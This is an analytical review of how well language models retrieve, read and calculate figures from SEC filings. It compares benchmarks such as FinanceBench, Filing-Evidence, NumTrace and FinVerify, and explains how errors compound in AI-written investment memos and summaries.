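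When the OpenAI model did the initial search, reranking put the right figure first more often. With the better Voyage AI embeddings, reranking pushed correct passages down the list. After reranking, the two setups performed almost equally well, probably because the reranker replaced the original order with its own. A reranker is therefore worth adding only if it ranks passages better than the initial search does, which a firm can test on its own documents.

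The 95% figure probably slightly overstates how well the search works. Miola and colleagues counted a passage as relevant if it contained the right number, even if the number described something else. The published scores also combine all the banks, so they show that search can work across varied formats but not how much the variation lowers performance. The experiments date from late 2024 and early 2025.

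### Agents that read and search again

An ordinary system searches once, and the model has to use whatever results it gets. An agent can check the results and search again if they come from the wrong year. Suresh and colleagues' system, AgenticRAG, gives a model three tools for this. "Search" accepts up to five differently worded queries at a time and returns up to ten short extracts for each, with titles and filenames. "Find" looks for words inside one document. "Open" displays up to 1,800 lines of a document, starting at any point the model specifies.

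For the Harrow question, an agent could search for the operating margin and see from the filename that the best match is the 2021 report. It could then search for the 2022 report, open it at the income statement and read the table with its headings intact. If the agent also needed the balance sheet, it could scroll to it. The system allows 15 rounds before forcing an answer. When the conversation grows too long, a fourth tool makes the model summarize its findings and drop the documents it no longer needs.

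With GPT-5-mini, the agent scored 92% on FinanceBench, only two points below what the same model scored when given the evidence pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well with the same tools.

Suresh and colleagues list 24% for conventional retrieval and 33% for an agent limited to keyword tools, but they do not name the models used for either score. The rise from 24% to 92% could therefore reflect a better model as well as a better search. Their experiment on BRIGHT, a test built from Stack Exchange questions, separates the two more clearly. A single search put a relevant document first for 8% of questions, while GPT-5-mini, using the same search engine repeatedly, did so for 43%. Those questions are not about finance, but the comparison makes it likely that repeated searching accounts for much of the rise to 92%.

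The agent used an average of 114,800 tokens per FinanceBench question, 7.8 times as many as a single search. Suresh and colleagues suggest sending simple questions to conventional retrieval and saving the agent for complex ones. They also found that the agent struggled when a question had about seven relevant documents, because it tends to read a few promising files closely. An analyst who asks for a comparison of seven competitors would need a system that reads more files, each less closely.

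### Fetching the figure instead of the page

XBRL International objected to FinanceBench's use of PDFs instead of tagged data. If the objection is right, much of the work of finding the right filing and page is unnecessary. For its own trial, the organization converted the tagged reports to JSON, a common data format, before giving them to GPT-4.

The objection is strong for FinanceBench's metrics-generated questions, which make up most of the full set and draw on the tagged financial statements. A program can fetch revenue for fiscal 2022 by its tag, without ranking passages or risking the loss of table headings.

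The case for using tagged data is weaker for the other questions. The question about which segment held back 3M's growth, excluding acquisitions and disposals, depends on figures from management's account of the year in Item 7, which companies do not have to tag. They also do not have to tag the financial tables in an earnings release. Analysts also ask mostly about text. Choi and colleagues classified 84.5% of the FinDER queries as qualitative, such as questions about risks or governance. FinanceBench set out to test whether models can use documents as firms store them, which a test using tagged data would not have shown.

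In *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026) used the FinDER queries to test giving a model direct access to data. They used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call outside tools, to connect GPT-4o mini to the financial database of LSEG, which owns the London Stock Exchange. The model could request an income statement, for instance, by giving the company, period and scale. LSEG cleans this data before selling it, so the experiment tests the general idea behind XBRL International's proposal but not the SEC tags themselves.

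The system correctly answered 69.7% of the 990 questions about financials and 50% of the others. Its best result was 80.4%, on multi-step calculations for which it had fetched relevant data. It fetched highly relevant data for 67% of the financial questions but only 13% of the rest. This supports the argument, made in reply to XBRL International, that a database of figures cannot cover most of what analysts ask.

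The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The published totals imply that the system was also right on about 61% of the financial questions for which it had not fetched highly relevant data. On the other questions, relevant data made no difference. Either the model already knew many of the answers or the judge, which was also GPT-4o mini, was lenient. Mansouri and colleagues report no run with ordinary document retrieval, so their results cannot show that direct access is more accurate.

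Direct access also requires the user to be more precise. A question written for one 10-K often leaves out the year, because the document supplies it. A query to a database with decades of figures must specify the period, and if the user doesn't give one, the model has to request one or assume one.

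## Reading the right figure and calculating with it

A model with the right page in its prompt still has to choose the right numbers and combine them correctly. GPT-4-Turbo got 22 of the 150 FinanceBench questions wrong even when given the evidence pages.

Suppose an analyst asks how much Harrow Tools' revenue grew in the third quarter of 2025. Harrow's 10-Q gives the figures in one line, in USD millions: "Net revenues 1,050 975 3,090 2,880". The first two figures cover the three months to September 2025 and September 2024, and the last two cover the nine months to the same dates. Quarterly revenue therefore grew by 75 ÷ 975, or 7.7%. A model could get other answers from the same filing.

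| Error | Calculation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong row (cost of sales) | 25 ÷ 605 | 4.1% |
| Wrong period (nine months) | 210 ÷ 2,880 | 7.3% |
| Wrong segment (power tools only) | 40 ÷ 400 | 10.0% |
| Wrong basis (currency effects removed) | 59 ÷ 975 | 6.1% |
| Wrong formula (divided by the new figure) | 75 ÷ 1,050 | 7.1% |
| Wrong sign (years reversed) | −75 ÷ 975 | −7.7% |
| Wrong unit (dollars given as a percentage) | 1,050 − 975 | 75% |
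| Arithmetic slip | 75 ÷ 975 | 7.9% |

A scale error would cancel out in this percentage, as it did in Harrow's operating margin, but not in an answer given in dollars.

Only the 7.9% reply contains an arithmetic error, so an analyst who repeated the arithmetic in the other seven would find nothing wrong.

### How tables lose their columns

In a printed 10-Q, alignment and headings keep the four revenue figures apart. Most systems convert the table to plain text before the model receives it, which *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) describes as standard practice in industry. That test converted spreadsheets to text with commas between the cells. The conversion removed the bold type that marks subtotals and the borders that separate data from notes. It also kept hidden rows and columns, so a model could use a figure that a person looking at the sheet would not see.

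*On the Comprehensibility of Multi-structured Financial Documents using LLMs and Pre-processing Tools* (2025) traces many wrong answers to this loss of structure. Without merged cells and alignment, a subtotal looks like any other row. Models also took values from the wrong table when two tables had the same headings.

Conversion software can make the right figure harder to identify even when it copies every digit correctly. *ParseBench-2* (2026) lists such faults, including a header that should cover two columns but shrinks to one. In Harrow's 10-Q, the heading "Nine months ended" would then shift one column to the left, over 975, the revenue for a single quarter. Another fault joins two tables on a page and turns the second table's header into an ordinary row. A model could then apply the first table's years or scale to the second table's figures.

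One remedy is to repeat the headings next to each number, as in "Net revenues, three months ended September 30, 2024: 975". This uses more tokens but doesn't depend on alignment. It will not always be enough, because *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) points out that captions, footnotes and the rest of the page can also determine what a number means. In that test, many failures came after the system had found partly relevant evidence, for example when a model had the right table but read the wrong row.

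### Arithmetic errors and input errors

When a model works out 75 ÷ 975 in its reply, it predicts the digits of the answer the way it predicts words. It can instead write a short program, and the computer that runs the program will divide correctly. Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, built a system that writes such programs, has better search and checks its answers. They compared its errors on FinQA with those of a basic system.

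| Type of error | Basic system | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 208 | 25 |
| Wrong figure extracted | 120 | 79 |
| Wrong formula or logic | 85 | 51 |
| Evidence in several tables | 76 | 77 |
| Misunderstood term | 47 | 34 |
| Total | 536 | 266 |

Shu and colleagues credit the programs with removing 88% of the arithmetic errors, which fell from 208 to 25. But when they made the full system reason in words instead of code, its accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points, or about 42 questions. Much of the reduction in arithmetic errors therefore probably came from other changes, such as having the model write out its steps.

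The errors involving several tables did not decline. In one example, the system had to calculate the Asia-Pacific segment's share of revenue. It divided the segment's $1,283 million by $4,892 million, a total that still included sales between the company's own segments. The consolidated total, in a table on another page, was $4,731 million. The reply would be 26.2% instead of 27.1%, and no program could correct that without the other table.

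The line between an arithmetic error and a wrong formula is also less clear than the table suggests. Another question was about the compound annual growth rate of operating expenses, which rose from $2,847 million to $3,214 million in two years. The formula is

growth rate = (final value ÷ first value)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

which gives 6.25%, although the paper prints 6.24%. A model reasoning in words divided the total growth by two and got 6.45%. Shu and colleagues call this an arithmetic error, but the model did its sums correctly and used the wrong formula.

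Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, measured how accuracy falls as calculations get longer. They hid numbers in sentences from S&P 500 companies' 10-Ks and asked models to fill them in using the tables in the same report. The best models of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made errors in 10% to 20% of cases that required several steps. Some small open models scored close to zero on the hardest type of case.

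Such calculations are rare in the reports themselves. In a pilot study, financial experts classified 300 numbers that a reader could recover from the tables. A reader could copy 212 of them from a single cell, and only eight required three or more measures or a series of steps. A system that mainly looks up figures will therefore depend much more on reading than on arithmetic.

### Symbolic tests of calculation

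*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) tests calculation separately from reading by putting every input in the question. It uses 290 expert-reviewed question templates on 58 financial topics, such as compound interest. A program fills each template with new numbers and computes every step of the solution, so models are unlikely to have memorized the answers and the researchers can see where a calculation went wrong.

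Xie and colleagues tested 26 models, most of them on 2,900 questions, and accepted final answers within 5% of the correct value. GPT-4.1 did best with 84.7%, and all models did worse on problems with more steps. The 5% margin is generous, since either 7.4% or 8.0% would count as correct for Harrow's growth of 7.7%.

The researchers also classified by hand the errors that six models made on the same 200 questions. GPT-5-mini got 39 wrong. It misapplied a financial concept in 19, miscalculated in 15, got the units or precision wrong in three, and got the sign wrong in two. Finance-Qwen, a small model tuned for finance, got 180 wrong. In 34 of these, it invented a quantity that was not in the question, such as a share count.

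Some of these labels are doubtful. GPT-5-mini correctly stated that 3,592,610.3 × 1.8632 = 6,693,751.51, but Xie and colleagues call the multiplication incorrect and give it as an example of a computational error. Any mistake must have come earlier, perhaps from rounding. One of the sign errors arose because the model subtracted the old value from the new one, as most analysts would, while the reference solution did the reverse.

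### Filing-Evidence: wrong answers with genuine quotes

A firm that wants to keep its documents in-house may prefer a small model that runs on its own computer. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten such models, each from a different developer and small enough for a single consumer graphics card. The test, Filing-Evidence, has 1,000 questions about 90 recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs from 45 large US companies, with reference answers taken from the companies' XBRL tags.

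Each model received a question and three pages in random order. For 875 questions, one of the pages contained the answer. For the other 125, none did, and the correct reply was "not found". The model had to give a value, its scale, the page number and a word-for-word quote. A program then checked that it could read the reply, that the model had received the page it cited, that the quote appeared on that page, and that the quote contained the value. These checks did not use the reference answer, so a firm could run them on its own questions.

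The next table shows the results for three setups. In the plain setup, the model answered once. In the retry setup, a model whose answer failed a check was told which check and tried again. In the reasoning setup, models with a reasoning mode reasoned at length before answering. "Correct" is the percentage of the 875 answerable questions answered correctly, and "undetected" is the number of wrong values that passed every check.

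| Model | Plain: correct | Plain: undetected | Retry: correct | Retry: undetected | Reasoning: correct | Reasoning: undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7 | 36 | 84.5 | 36 | 74.6 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4 | 112 | 77.4 | 118 | 80.7 | 56 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3 | 64 | 76.2 | 72 | 81.3 | 38 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9 | 110 | 73.0 | 111 | 82.3 | 61 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 66.7 | 77 | 69.6 | 86 | – | – |
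| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4 | 117 | 64.3 | 134 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 | 102 | 62.7 | 124 | – | – |
| Phi-4 | 57.3 | 151 | 60.8 | 167 | – | – |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3 | 105 | 42.4 | 105 | 54.4 | 72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1 | 70 | 17.3 | 70 | – | – |

In the plain setup, 5,293 correct answers and 944 wrong ones passed every check, so an analyst who trusted every answer that passed would have been wrong about 15% of the time. This error rate ranged from 5% with Qwen3.5-9B to 32% with OLMo-3-7B. These figures exclude another 73 answers that passed even though the requested number was not on any of the three pages.

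Of the 944 undetected errors, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit. Another 30% came from the correct line but the wrong period or column, and 13% were other wrong items. In the first two groups, the quote is genuine and contains the digits the model reported, so the program does not reject it.

In one example, Qwen3.5-9B was asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months ended September 30, 2025. It quoted the correct line, which has four figures in millions of dollars: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145, where parentheses mark negative numbers. The model answered −2,874, but the reference answer is 3,145. Because Nandula used the latest filings available in mid-November 2026, the third figure is presumably for 2026 and the fourth for 2025. Although its quote passed every check, the model reported a loss instead of a gain and was off by about $6 billion.

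The models did best on current-period figures from the main financial statements, averaging 79% correct. They averaged about 67% on prior-period figures from the same statements, 46% on segment figures and 41% on numbers in running text. A firm that tested a model only on this year's revenue and profit would overestimate its overall accuracy.

### Retrying and reasoning

Retries raised every model's accuracy, by between 0.1 and 3.9 percentage points, but did not reduce undetected errors for any model. Across the ten models, they added 204 correct answers and 79 undetected errors. A retry tells the model which check it failed, and the model can then find another line that contains its wrong value. If a user treats failed answers as refusals and considers an undetected error three times as bad as a correct answer is good, the added errors outweigh the added correct answers.

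Reasoning worked better. Among the five models that have the mode, it cut undetected errors from 427 to 243 and raised accuracy for four. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, which reached the 8,192-token limit on 180 questions and gave no readable answer to 88 of them. On the answerable questions it finished within the limit, it scored 85.1%, compared with 84.4% without reasoning. But the models generated between 8 and 67 times as many tokens when reasoning.

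Nandula suggests requiring the model to also quote the column heading and the statement of units. This would address both common errors, but the study did not test it.

The 57% share for scale and units needs some caution. Models had to report the scale in a separate field, so some may have copied the number correctly but filled in that field incorrectly. For 30 questions, the evidence page did not state the units, though excluding those questions lowers the share only to 54%. The grading program assigned error types using fixed rules, and Nandula did not do the planned manual review of those assignments. An AI assistant, not a person, checked samples of the questions and reference answers. The test also ignored plus and minus signs, so it would have missed a model that reported a loss as a gain of the same size.

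Taking a figure from the wrong column may be more dangerous for an analyst than getting the scale wrong, even though it is less common. Revenue of $4.2 million for a company as large as Harrow would look odd to most analysts, but last year's revenue would look plausible.

### NumTrace: what a number refers to

Larger models make fewer of these errors on ordinary statements but still struggle with less familiar documents. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions, using a collection of 2,163 SEC documents. Each model wrote its own search queries, quoted the figures it needed, chose the formulas and wrote a short report with citations.

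The scoring program then checked each number in the report separately. The value check compared the digits with those in the cited source, ignoring scale, and tested any arithmetic. The binding check tested whether the number belonged to the right company or group, concept, period and unit. Zhu, White and colleagues call a claim that passes the value check but fails the binding check "right number, wrong account".

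GPT-6 Astra reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares of Take-Two Interactive, a video game company, at the end of 2022. A filing did list 256 shares, but for only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A program that only checked whether the number appeared in the source would have accepted the answer.

| Share of scored claims | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
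|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the value check | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Passed the binding check | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Right number, wrong account | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| – in financial statements | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| – in tables of executives' deferred pay | 1.0% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| – in investment managers' holdings | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |

The low error rates for financial statements are good news for analysts who ask the leading models standard questions. Of the three models' 394 "right number, wrong account" errors, 313 (79%) concerned Form 13F, the quarterly report in which large investment managers list their shareholdings. Some of the form's rules are not printed next to the numbers. Values are in thousands of dollars in reports filed before January 3, 2023, and in dollars since then. A group's total includes an affiliated manager's shares only if the filings tie those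 shares to the group. On questions about group totals, fewer than half of each model's claims passed the binding check, and the most common mistake was to report one manager's holding as the group's.

Some answers classed as "right number, wrong account" are less bad than the term suggests. When asked how much of ExxonMobil's debt was due within a year, GPT-6 Astra gave $4.89 billion "of long-term debt due within one year". It described the figure accurately but left out $63 million of bank loans. The program also put correct calculations with the wrong inputs in this group.

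The exact percentages depend heavily on the scoring program. Claude's binding score rose from 70.8% to 93.8% as Zhu, White and colleagues corrected faults in the program, although the model's answers had not changed. A financial analyst later reviewed 360 claims, and the review implied a binding pass rate of 88.0% across the three models, compared with the program's 90.6%. The results for group totals are based on only nine groups, and for some questions the search did not return all the evidence. Claude and GPT-6 Astra declined to answer about one in six requested items, while DeepSeek declined one in thirty. DeepSeek's error rate may therefore be higher partly because it answered a larger share of the items.

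### Why studies disagree about the most common error

*FinVerify*, a paper mainly about a method for checking answers, examines 190 wrong answers and attributes almost none of them to arithmetic. The wrong answers come from a public dataset in which agents using five different models answered questions about companies with data tools.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76% |
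| Wrong definition, method or interpretation | 32 | 17% |
| Figures that are not comparable | 8 | 4% |
| Wrong or unavailable period | 3 | 2% |
| Arithmetic or sign error | 2 | 1% |

One agent had to describe how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed. It needed the table for continuing operations but queried the one for total pre-tax income. As a result, it reported an 8.9% drop in Walmart's non-US income, which had actually grown by 65.6%. Another agent calculated that lower interest rates would change Citibank's pension expense by −$6 million (−27 + 21), but described the result as an increase.

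The results differ from those of Filing-Evidence, where scale and unit errors were the most common, mostly because the two studies used different methods. Nandula gave each model the right page and counted only wrong answers with a genuine quote, which rules out most cases of missing evidence. The questions also asked models to copy a number rather than calculate one, so arithmetic errors could hardly occur. The agents in *FinVerify* had to fetch their own data, and a failure at that stage counted as an evidence error whatever happened later.

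The categories overlap too. Someone could classify the Walmart error as using the wrong table, accounting measure or evidence. Jiang and colleagues separate unit errors from period errors in Fin-RATE but put wrong formulas and wrong arithmetic in one category.

The *FinVerify* labels are also weaker evidence than their precision suggests, because Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned each one in a single call and no person validated them. One questionable example involves an agent that compared Walmart's fiscal 2025 with Tesla's fiscal 2024. The paper presents this as a mismatch of periods, but Walmart's fiscal 2025 ended in January 2025, so the two periods share eleven months. Walmart's fiscal 2024 would have been a worse match because it shares only one month with Tesla's.

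Arithmetic's share of financial errors therefore varies widely, from 1% in *FinVerify* to 39% in Shu and colleagues' basic system and 67% for Qwen 2.5, a small model in FinChain. A firm deciding what to fix should classify a sample of its own system's errors, because a calculator will help little if the system mostly fetches the wrong table.

### Analysts' conventions

Many of the 32 errors of definition or method in *FinVerify* depend on what analysts consider the normal way to calculate a measure. In one case, an agent was asked how significant Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment was. It divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. *FinVerify* instead divides by the combined revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both totals. Its answer is reasonable given the loosely worded question, and a reader could use it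 safely if the agent named the denominator.

In *FinanceQA*, Mateega, Georgescu and Tang (2025) of AfterQuery built an early test around such conventions, using annotators who had worked at hedge funds, private equity firms or investment banks. They criticized FinanceBench for testing mostly simple extraction. Its questions about debt, for instance, leave out operating lease obligations, which many analysts count as debt.

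One of Mateega and colleagues' conventions concerns accounts payable days, a measure of how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. The formula is payables divided by annual cost of sales, multiplied by 365. Suppose Harrow owed suppliers $350 million at the end of 2024 and $420 million at the end of 2025, and its cost of sales for 2025 was $2,520 million. Year-end payables give 61 days, and the average of the two balances gives 56. They accept only the average, because cost of sales builds up over the whole year. By the same logic, FinanceBench's reference answer on inventory turnover at AES would be wrong, because it uses year-end inventory.

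Of the four models tested, OpenAI's o1 did best overall, with 48.7%. The models did much better on general finance questions than on work with a filing.

| Model | Basic questions on a filing | Questions that need an assumption | General concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 2.2% | 62.5% |
| o1 | 42.1% | 2.2% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.1% | 4.3% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6% | 2.2% | 51.6% |

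These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models are about two years old, and every question on a filing was about one company, the retailer Costco. Judging by the percentages, only 46 questions needed an assumption, so a score of 2.2% means one correct answer.

The assumption questions also conflict with hallucination tests like FailSafeQA, in which a model should decline to answer when the document lacks the information. One question asks for Costco's variable lease assets in 2023, which the 10-K does not report. The expected answer estimates them by assuming that the ratio of variable to operating lease assets equals the ratio of variable to operating lease costs. Such an estimate can be useful to an analyst if the model states the assumption, but presenting the same number as Costco's reported figure would be a hallucination.

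Conventions can also differ between accounting systems. Mateega and colleagues fault the models for not splitting operating lease expense into interest and depreciation when they calculate adjusted EBITDA. International standards require companies to split most lease costs this way. Under US rules, which Costco follows, the cost of an operating lease remains a single operating expense. Some analysts add it back, but an answer that doesn't could be just as defensible.

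Training can teach a model one set of conventions. Mateega and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 9,078 examples, and its score rose from 44.7% to 73.7% on basic questions and from 2.2% to 15.2% on questions that needed an assumption. The same annotators supplied both the test and the basis for the training examples, so part of the gain probably reflects their preferences. An analyst at a firm with different conventions would do better to put the formula in the question, as FinanceBench does in most of its metrics questions, and ask the model to list the inputs it used.

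## How errors add up in long reports and multi-step research

A full report on Harrow Tools would make dozens of claims, and the reader would not know which of them to distrust. Even a low error rate per claim gives a high chance that such a report contains an error somewhere. If each claim is wrong with probability *p*, it is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent claims are all right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Therefore

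probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

For 95% of its 50-claim reports to be free of errors, a model could get only about one claim in a thousand wrong.

The formula assumes that every claim is equally likely to be wrong and that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another no more or less likely. In practice, errors often share a cause. This changes how they are spread across reports, but not the average number per report, *n* × *p*. Suppose a model writes 100 reports of 50 claims each and gets 1% of the claims wrong, or 50 in total. Those errors could fall in 50 different reports or all in one. If they are independent, about 39 reports contain at least one.

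### 1,440 investment memos

In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had each of four systems write a memo on 30 large companies for each of 12 quarters. Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked as agents, while models from DeepSeek and Qwen wrote each memo in a single call. Every system received the company's 10-Q or 10-K, its earnings release and other official documents for the quarter, and was told to use only these and write 900 to 1,200 words plus a table. A program then split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the same documents.

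The documents contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the system, but 37% to 41% of the memos had at least one contradicted claim. The predicted share in the table comes from applying the formula to each system's averages.

| System | Claims per memo | Claims contradicted | Memos affected, predicted | Memos affected, observed | Contradicted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
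| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.9% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.6% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.3% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.1% | 1.54 |

Luo and colleagues give the formula but do not use it for prediction, because errors may cluster. Errors clearly clustered for Codex, which had the highest error rate per claim and made the most claims. If its errors had been independent, about 68% of its memos would have contained at least one. Only 37% did, and those memos averaged about three errors each. Twenty-five had six or more contradicted claims, while fewer than one would be expected if errors were independent. Those 25 memos, 7% of Codex's memos, contained at least 150 of its 402 contradicted claims.

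Codex therefore looks slightly better than the others by the share of affected memos but clearly worse by the number of errors. The differences in share were at most about four points, with 360 memos per system, and could be chance. Price also made little difference to the share, though at list prices a Codex memo cost about $1.50 and a Qwen memo about four cents.

Some of the clustering comes from repetition. Codex wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents, while the other three systems did so twice in total. In its memo on Home Depot's fourth quarter of fiscal 2024, Codex wrote in three sections that comparable sales growth was not disclosed, although the earnings release gives it as 0.8%. Most of the memo's seven contradicted claims are repeats of this statement or of one figure for sales per square foot.

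### What the memo count includes and misses

A contradicted claim may not matter to an investor, since a slightly wrong growth rate in a minor segment is counted the same as a wrong profit figure. Luo and colleagues present the share of affected memos as a reason to check a memo, not as a measure of harm.

Most of the contradictions are real. Human reviewers examined 200 and confirmed 188, including 46 of the 50 from Claude Code. Even if 8% of all Claude Code's contradictions were wrongly flagged, and each was the only one in its memo, removing them would lower the share of its memos with contradictions only from 41% to about 36%.

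Errors that the program missed are a bigger uncertainty. Luo and colleagues also describe an audit of claims the program had marked as verified, but the preprint has placeholders where the results should be. An average memo contains about 24 claims marked as verified. If 1% of them were wrong, and the errors were independent, about a fifth of memos would contain at least one such error.

The Home Depot memo contains errors of this kind. Its section on the latest quarter gives sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. These add up to $153.2 billion, nearly four times the company's total quarterly sales of $39.7 billion, so they must be full-year figures. The program marked all three claims "partially verified". It gave the same label to a statement that no listed measure had declined, although the memo had just reported a 0.3% fall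 in decor sales. The true share of memos with an error is therefore probably higher than 37% to 41%.

The program also had trouble with claims about events after the quarter ended, and a memo's whole outlook can depend on one such claim. No sentence in the documents directly contradicts these claims, so the program tended to mark them "unverified", which does not count as an error.

### How an early error carries through

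Errors can also cluster when an agent calculates one figure from another. Suppose an analyst asks an agent what Harrow's shares are worth. Harrow's operating margin is 12.0%, but the agent uses the adjusted margin of 14.0%, which leaves out restructuring costs. It then forecasts revenue of $4,500 million, values the company at ten times operating income, subtracts net debt of $900 million and divides by 100 million shares.

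| Step | With the right margin | With the wrong margin |
|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 12.0% | 14.0% |
| Forecast operating income | $540 million | $630 million |
| Value of the company | $5,400 million | $6,300 million |
| Value of the shares | $4,500 million | $5,400 million |
| Value per share | $45 | $54 |

The agent makes one mistake, and its next four calculations are correct but build on the wrong figure, so all five figures are wrong. The error grows from 17% of operating income to 20% of the share value because the debt stays the same. If the shares trade at $48, the mistake makes them look underpriced when they are overpriced.

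The formula also roughly estimates how often a long task goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, would complete ten steps without an error about 60% of the time. This estimate is too low if the agent notices and corrects some of its mistakes.

An agent can notice some of its mistakes but not others. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the web pages that agents tried to open. For Claude Fable 5, 26.7% of these pages were on sites that had not come up in its searches, so the model had supplied the addresses from memory. These addresses failed much more often than those it found by searching. A failed page uses up time and tokens, but the agent gets an error message and can search again. It gets no error message when it reads a plausible margin from the wrong table.

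A weak agent may also base later steps on invented sources. *Finance Agent Benchmark* describes Meta's Llama 4 Maverick making up documents and then trying to extract information from them.

### When a summary changes the decision

Agents often summarize long documents before using them. A summary can cause errors in the next step even if every statement in it is true, because it may leave out caveats needed to interpret a figure.

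Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested how often this changes an investment view. They used management's discussion of results from 300 10-Qs and 297 earnings-call transcripts, all from S&P 100 companies in fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4-mini summarized each text in a fixed number of bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then each separately rated the company as bearish, neutral or bullish (roughly sell, hold or buy).

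A model may give different answers to the same text, so some views would change even without a summary. To measure this, Lee and colleagues had each deciding model read the full original again. The table shows how often the view differed from the one based on the first reading, averaged over the two models.

| Text given to the deciding model | 10-Q discussions | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
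| Summary from a simple prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary from a prompt that asks for caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better supported of two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Simple summaries changed the view more than four times as often as a second reading did, so the deciding models' own inconsistency explains only a small part of the effect.

Missing caveats explain some of the rest. Lee and colleagues used a language model to split each text into separate facts and classify them. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the 10-Q discussions but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing facts of these kinds back to summaries that had changed the view, the original view returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of other facts restored it in only 16% to 19%, so the extra length alone does not explain the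 recovery. For earnings calls, the difference was smaller.

On one of the earnings calls, Lockheed Martin's management described the company's opportunity in Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, as fluid and not yet possible to quantify. A summary that mentioned the opportunity without that caveat would be accurate but too optimistic.

Even when Lee and colleagues allowed summaries of up to 40 bullet points in a smaller test, views still changed much more often than on rereading. The choice of summarizing model also mattered, since summaries of the same document by any two of the four models they compared led to different views about a quarter of the time.

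A prompt that asked for caveats lowered the rate for 10-Q discussions by about ten points at little extra cost. In the last setup, an agent received summaries from two models, checked their disagreements against the source and chose one summary. Its advantage over the better prompt was small enough to be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues treat the view based on the full text as the standard, but they did not compare it with an analyst's judgment. A model can misjudge a full filing too, so a changed view is not necessarily worse. They tried the method in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. Their published percentages imply that the link between forecasts and actual returns was about an eighth weaker with simple summaries than with full documents. This suggests that the summaries lost useful information, but the test covers only three quarters and they report only relative changes.

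### Finance Agent Benchmark

Tests of whole research tasks measure the combined effect of searching, reading and calculating. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) has 537 questions in nine categories. An easy one is what Salesforce's revenue was in a single quarter. A hard one is how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions if it used its cash and borrowed up to twice its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. The agents could search the web and the SEC's database, save pages and query them.

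A judge model compared each answer with the expert's, checking separately for missing key points and for contradictions. An answer could fail on either check. OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 46.8% accuracy across the categories. It took about three minutes per question, compared with 17 for the experts, but the experts have no accuracy score for comparison.

Vals AI, the company behind the test, has revised it three times. For the version described in its *Finance Agent v1.1*, finance professionals rechecked the questions, and the company replaced many phrases such as "current year" with dates. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 64.37% in May 2026. This score covers only the 337 questions that Vals AI keeps secret, and part of the rise from 46.8% may come from clearer questions and a different judge.

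Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* has 927 questions aimed at the work of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped to 51.51% on this version. On October 29, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first with 65.40%, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash with 61.44%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.88% and GPT-6 Astra 53.54%. All scores come from three runs per model on 450 secret questions.

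Each question has a list of weighted checks, some of which are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must contain. An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero, and any other answer earns credit for the checks it passes. At most 35% of Gemini 4 Argon's answers can have failed a dealbreaker, because a higher share would have put its score below 65%. Those failures could be false figures, missing figures or answers that ran out of time, and the score does not distinguish between them.

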